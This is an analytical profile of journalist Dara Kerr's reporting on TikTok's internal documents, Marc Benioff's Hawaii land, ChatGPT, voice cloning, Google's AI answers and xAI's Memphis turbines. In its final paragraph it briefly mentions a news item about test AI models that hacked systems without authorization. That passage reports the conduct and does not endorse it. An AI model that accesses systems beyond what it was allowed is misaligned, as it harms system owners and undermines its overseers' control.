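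Kerr also used public records to report on Amazon during the pandemic. According to her author page at The Markup, California safety records showed that the company had reported no worker deaths or hospitalizations from Covid-19. Such reports to regulators may not reflect how many workers fell ill. In another story, workers said they struggled to get sick leave and information about outbreaks.

Many carjacked drivers had no workers' compensation because of their employment status, and Kerr also reported on lobbying over that status. In June 2021 she and Varner reported that Uber and Lyft had given tens of thousands of dollars to Black and Latino community groups in several states, hoping the groups would help persuade lawmakers not to classify drivers as employees. She later covered a measure whose wording gig companies and a local Teamsters union had helped shape.

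## Covering technology and AI companies at NPR and The Guardian US

At The Markup, Kerr had struggled to get figures that Uber, Lyft and other companies kept private. Several of her main stories at NPR relied instead on records that companies had to give to others, such as regulators or state attorneys general. In October 2024, a mistake in a Kentucky court filing let anyone read one set of those records by copying and pasting the text.

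### The TikTok documents

Fourteen attorneys general had investigated TikTok for more than two years when states sued the company on October 8, alleging that it had designed its app to addict young people and had deceived the public about the risks. The states had signed confidentiality agreements with TikTok, so their complaints were released with passages blacked out. In Kentucky's complaint, however, the blacked-out words were still in the file, and Kentucky Public Radio recovered about 30 pages by copying and pasting the text.

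Sylvia Goodman of Kentucky Public Radio did that reporting, according to Louisville Public Media's *Kentucky's TikTok lawsuit revealed executives knew about app's effect on teens* (2024). After the station published excerpts, a judge sealed the whole complaint at the attorney general's request. NPR then reviewed all the redacted passages and published its own account, *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), on October 11 with bylines for Allyn, Goodman and Kerr. Kerr therefore shares credit for NPR's analysis but did not discover the material.

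The passages on TikTok's time-limit tool are among the most damaging. The tool prompted teenagers to stop after 60 minutes a day, but in a test their average use fell only from 108.5 minutes to 107. TikTok released and promoted it anyway, and one project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Allyn and colleagues reported that TikTok judged the tool by whether it improved public trust through media coverage. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* lists this as the first of three measures, none of which was a reduction in teenagers' screen time. Kentucky also alleged that TikTok planned to reconsider the design if the tool cut teenagers' use by more than 10%.

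Other passages concerned what teenagers saw. TikTok employees opened test accounts, and one employee reached a stream of negative videos within 20 minutes of following several accounts about pain and sadness. Kentucky's investigators concluded that TikTok had changed its algorithm to show fewer people it considered unattractive. The company told moderators not to act on reports that a user was under 13 unless the account itself listed an age under 13. After Forbes reported in 2022 that adults were paying minors to strip on livestreams, TikTok investigated and confirmed that the problem was widespread. Two days after reporting on these passages, NPR returned to the livestream finding in OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024).

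TikTok had found that users form a habit after 260 videos. Kentucky's investigators converted this into "under 35 minutes" by counting 8 seconds per video, their example of how short a video can be. At 30 seconds each, 260 videos would take more than two hours. The investigators also wrote "addicted" for what TikTok had measured as a habit, and the article quotes their calculation without questioning it. TikTok also failed to remove between 30% and 100% of violating content in six categories of harm to minors, according to its internal figures. Without the number of videos in each category, it is unclear whether 100% meant a handful of videos or thousands.

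TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, called it "highly irresponsible" to publish material under a court seal. He said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context," and he pointed to safeguards such as default time limits and the removal of suspected underage users. The reporters could not rule out cherry-picking, because they mostly had the state's summaries of TikTok's documents. Some of the documents dated from 2019 to 2021. But missing context would hardly change the result of the time-limit test.

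The article opens by describing "a company unconcerned with the harms" to teenagers. That description is the reporters' own judgment, and it fits the executives better than the staff, some of whom had proposed warnings on beauty filters and a campaign about low self-esteem.

### Marc Benioff's land in Hawaii

Kerr assembled the records herself for her investigation of land purchases in Waimea, a town of about 10,000 people on Hawaii's Big Island. In a radio interview about the story, Kerr (2024) said she knew the town well because her family had long ties to it and she had briefly attended elementary school there. When she visited in November 2023, residents were talking about how much land Marc Benioff, the billionaire chief executive of the software company Salesforce, was buying.

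Kerr compared property maps with company registrations at Hawaii's Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs. In *A tech billionaire is quietly buying up land in Hawaii* (NPR, February 28, 2024), she reported that Benioff had bought at least 38 parcels since 2000 through a nonprofit and at least six limited liability companies, which let an owner keep his name off the records. The companies shared a post office box and a registered agent in California. Benioff's name was on none of the paperwork, but he did not dispute her findings. The land covered more than 600 acres and had a market value of nearly $100 million. He had bought 22 of the Waimea parcels since 2020.

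Kerr then sorted the parcels by purpose. Eleven were for philanthropy, mainly affordable housing, and Benioff said he planned a charitable use for a twelfth, which covers 158 acres. He was turning commercial property in town into a community center. The other 24 parcels were for him and his family, and Kerr concluded that most of his purchases were for personal use. That is true by number of parcels but not by land area, since those 24 cover about 165 acres, little more than a quarter of the total. The main housing project alone covers 282 acres.

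The records are weaker evidence on the residents' main worry, the cost of housing. Waimea's median home price had risen 87% since before the pandemic, to more than $1 million. Benioff had often paid more than market value, but Kerr did not estimate how much of the increase his purchases had caused. He sent her a conservative think tank's report that blamed regulation for high prices instead of outside buyers. Nearly all of the 18 residents she interviewed asked her not to use their names, because they did not want to be seen as criticizing a man with so much influence in town.

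Benioff's dealings with Kerr became part of the story. He first texted one of her NPR colleagues after hearing she was asking questions. In December he spoke with her for 90 minutes by video, then texted her often about his donations. About a week after the call, he announced the housing project and told her she had inspired him to do so.

Shortly before their in-person interview in January, Benioff phoned Kerr, demanded to know the story's title and mentioned that he knew the exact area where she was staying. When she asked how, he answered, "It's my job." When they met, he brought up personal details about her and her family. The next day one of his employees confronted Kerr and a photographer outside one of his properties, and Benioff told her he was taking the matter to NPR's chief executive, John Lansing. Lansing confirmed that they had spoken but gave no details.

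Fortune (2024) summarized this as Benioff allegedly keeping tabs on her whereabouts. Kerr herself claimed less, because she never learned how he knew where she was staying.

### From ChatGPT to Google search

At NPR, Kerr covered the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In July 2023 the commission, the US consumer regulator, sent OpenAI a 20-page letter demanding records on whether ChatGPT had harmed people by producing false statements about them, and on how the company protected users' data. The Washington Post broke the story, and a person familiar with the matter confirmed the inquiry to NPR.

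Kerr's report *FTC investigating ChatGPT over potential consumer harm* (WRVO, 2023) gave two examples of the problems at issue. ChatGPT had invented a harassment accusation against a lawyer, and a bug had let some users see other people's chat histories and payment information. Kerr quoted the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, and Paul Barrett of New York University, who thought the agency had responded appropriately. Will Rinehart, a researcher at a Utah think tank, called the FTC's letter "clearly a shakedown." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was confident that the company followed the law. The report established what the FTC was asking but not whether OpenAI had broken any law.

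Kerr followed a longer story that year about driverless cars. San Francisco's police and fire departments complained that the cars had interfered with rescues, but California's transportation regulator voted 3–1 to let the companies expand, according to KUOW's summaries of her stories. The state later suspended the cars of Cruise, a General Motors company, after one struck a pedestrian, which was a different danger from the one the departments had described. In December Kerr looked back on what KUOW's headline called Cruise's "no good, terrible year."

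In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman and reinstated him five days later. Kerr (2023) reported in *OpenAI reinstates Sam Altman as its chief executive* that an estimated 97% of employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and Altman returned. She attributed the firing to "apparent differences" over how to balance AI safety with releasing new products. The word "apparent" was necessary because the article quotes OpenAI's announcement and a post by Altman but none of the directors who removed him, and it does not explain which safety concerns they had.

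Kerr had already covered impostors who used voice cloning when OpenAI presented Voice Engine, a tool that could copy a voice from a 15-second recording. In *Even OpenAI says its new voice cloning tool has major potential*, Kerr (2024) played listeners a human voice and a synthetic one and asked them to pick the human. Ari Lightman of Carnegie Mellon University said the copy sounded "fantastic." Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described scammers who call parents in their child's voice and ask for money. Kerr also played a robocall that had used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage voting in New Hampshire. The scams and the robocall involved older tools, so they showed only how people might misuse Voice Engine, which OpenAI was letting only a few people use.

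Farid accused AI developers of doing harm for profit. Kerr concluded in her own words that "profit is the bottom line" and that no company seemed to want to miss out on the billions AI could bring. This interpretation of the companies' motives is unusually direct for her NPR reports on AI.

Two weeks later Google fired 28 workers after a sit-in against Project Nimbus, its $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In *Google worker says the company is 'silencing our voices'*, Kerr (2024) interviewed Zelda Montes, a YouTube software engineer who had lost her job. Montes had worked there since 2022 but had heard of the contract only about six months earlier. She told Kerr that managers had repeatedly dismissed workers' concerns (WHRO, 2024). Kerr (2024) also reported in the radio interview that Google would keep investigating employees and the protest group would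 continue its campaign against the contract.

Kerr also continued to cover gig workers' pay. In 2023 she reported on a new hourly pay option at DoorDash, whose delivery workers often said they made less than the minimum wage. MPR News lists a later story by her about a state where Uber and Lyft drivers won a fight over minimum pay.

By November 2024, Google was placing AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. For *Google's AI Overview has no opt-out. That's making some people unhappy*, Kerr (2024) interviewed five users who disliked the feature. One was Jennifer Hamilton, a family doctor in Philadelphia who takes regular online tests that allow internet searches but forbid AI. Google's answers put her at risk of breaking the rules just by searching. Early versions of AI Overviews had recommended eating a rock a day and putting glue on pizza.

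Patrick Hall, who studies data ethics at George Washington University, told Kerr that an opt-out was "a simple best practice" and that Google probably left it out to keep people on its own pages. Google's spokesman said people found the tool helpful but did not answer her questions about an opt-out. Five critics can explain why some people object, but they can't show how common that view is. Kerr also said, without naming a source, that a search with generative AI used about ten times as much energy as an ordinary one.

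The summary of this story at KUOW describes technology companies as "force-feeding people AI." Kerr's narration in the broadcast is milder. The closest wording there is from Daniel Kepple, a user who complained that Google was "forcing this down our throats."

### Power for xAI in Memphis

Kerr's most detailed AI reporting at NPR was about a supercomputer in a South Memphis building. In June 2024 the city's chamber of commerce announced that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would build the machine, which Musk called the world's largest supercomputer. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, the district's city council member, learned about it from the evening news. Officials at the local utility had signed nondisclosure agreements.

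Kerr visited xAI's supercomputer building in Memphis in August with KeShaun Pearson, who leads Memphis Community Against Pollution. Her report, Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024), appeared on September 11. At least 18 portable gas turbines stood beside the building, none with an air permit. The county health department told NPR that it could regulate such turbines only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days, and that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was responsible. The EPA said it was "looking into the matter." The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, estimated that the turbines could emit 130 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

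Before xAI arrived, South Memphis already had high rates of asthma and a cancer rate four times the national average, so residents had reason to fear more pollution. But Kerr did not show that xAI had made anyone ill, and the 130 tons was an estimate of what the turbines could emit. Her best-supported findings were that the turbines were running without a permit from either agency and that each agency had a reason for not having acted. She also wrote that the project's speed and limited oversight had let xAI "skirt environmental rules." The county would have disputed this because it believed no permit was due yet.

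Kerr also checked the promised benefits. The utility expected 300 jobs, but xAI had only 37 openings listed, most of them in California. The mayor said the company would pay full property taxes. When NPR requested the utility's seven contracts with xAI under public records law, the utility refused because the requester was not a Tennessee citizen. Musk and xAI did not respond to Kerr.

On November 7 the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power provider, approved 150 megawatts for the site, according to WKMS's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024). A week later, Kerr reported on the radio that this was enough to power 100,000 homes, in *Regional power authority approves request for Musk's Memphis AI supercomputer project* (Kerr, 2024). In her report, the chamber's chief executive, Ted Townsend, called it "a defining moment for Memphis," while Amanda Garcia,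 a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, said the message to companies was that they need not worry about the environmental consequences for local people.

Later events supported the concerns about permits. *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that xAI had operated as many as 35 turbines without permits or controls on smog-causing pollution, and that it applied for permits six months after it started. The county approved 15 turbines in July 2025. Until then, it had maintained that xAI needed no permit, contrary to longstanding EPA policy, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

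The company then did the same across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group that gave notice of a lawsuit over turbines there. E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* reported that Mississippi regulators later permitted 41 turbines with 1.2 gigawatts of capacity, eight times the power approved for Memphis in 2024.

### Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI at The Guardian US

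Kerr covered the Southaven turbines again at The Guardian US. In June 2026, according to the press directory Journalist.net, she reported that the US Justice Department had asked a court to dismiss an NAACP lawsuit over the turbines. The government argued that the data center supported AI models vital to national security.

Journalist.net lists her Guardian articles from May to August 2026, and Bridgehead Communications, which tracks health coverage, lists six from January to August. Neither covers 2025, her first full year at the paper. The lists are good evidence of what she covers but weaker evidence of who wrote each article. Bridgehead extracts bylines automatically, and Journalist.net includes a political live blog, a format several reporters often contribute to. Only one article, about a Florida teenager who dropped his lawsuit against Meta in July, is on both lists.

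That lawsuit was part of the litigation over whether Meta's Facebook and Instagram addict teenagers, the largest subject on the Bridgehead list. Kerr's earlier coverage of the question at NPR included the 2023 Senate testimony of Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineer who said executives had ignored his warnings about Instagram. By 2026, juries were deciding such claims. One in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable, and another in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million.

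In July, Tennessee's lawyers told a Nashville jury that Meta had ignored its own research linking features such as autoplay to compulsive use, depression and self-harm. Meta's lawyers replied that the research showed the company was looking for risks so it could reduce them. The same question about how to interpret a company's internal studies had come up with the TikTok documents, but the Nashville jury could hear both sides' interpretations.

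At another trial in August, states accused Meta of hiding research, and a whistleblower testified that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had lied about his concern for child safety. Kerr reported that Meta had settled the case for up to $18 billion and agreed to major changes to Facebook and Instagram, in a story Bridgehead recorded on August 26.

Kerr's business coverage also included xAI because Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had acquired it in February 2026. Journalist.net lists her reports on SpaceX's record stock market debut in June and its first earnings as a listed company in August. Revenue rose 92% to $7.81 billion and the quarterly loss narrowed to $541 million, but the shares fell more than 8% in after-hours trading as investors worried about heavy spending. Starlink, the satellite internet service, was the only profitable division.

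Most of the listed stories about OpenAI cover lawsuits. In May a jury rejected Musk's claim that OpenAI had broken its founding agreement, and the judge dismissed the case because Musk had sued too late. Florida sued the company in June, alleging that it had ignored safety warnings and that ChatGPT had contributed to violence and self-harm. In July Apple accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. Kerr also returned that month to an older subject of hers, software that manages workers. Dozens of Meta employees alleged that AI had helped choose whom to lay off and had disproportionately selected people on leave. Meta said people made those decisions.

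### The AI harms in her stories

The AI harms that come up most often in these NPR and Guardian stories are false or deceptive output and the energy use and pollution of data centers. Each is central to about five stories. Those on false or deceptive output cover subjects including ChatGPT's invented accusations, cloned voices and Google's wrong answers. Those on data centers include both Memphis reports, a 2024 story on renewable power and a 2026 article on technology companies' climate goals. The Memphis reporting is the most detailed. Harm to children is a larger subject in her work overall, but most of that coverage is about social media.

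Kerr's NPR reports on ChatGPT, Altman's return, voice cloning, Google search and xAI do not mention human extinction. Neither do the summaries of her listed Guardian articles through August 2026. Extinction is therefore not a main subject of those articles, though they may mention it in passing.

Loss of control over AI comes up only in passing. The first Memphis story notes that the supercomputer, Colossus, shares its name with a computer that "goes rogue" in a science fiction film. A Guardian piece from August 2026 addresses the subject more directly, in an item about test models from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked systems without authorization. The piece also covers fake images in Google Earth and the collapse of a hedge fund, so it was probably a newsletter, and Kerr may not have written the item about the models.
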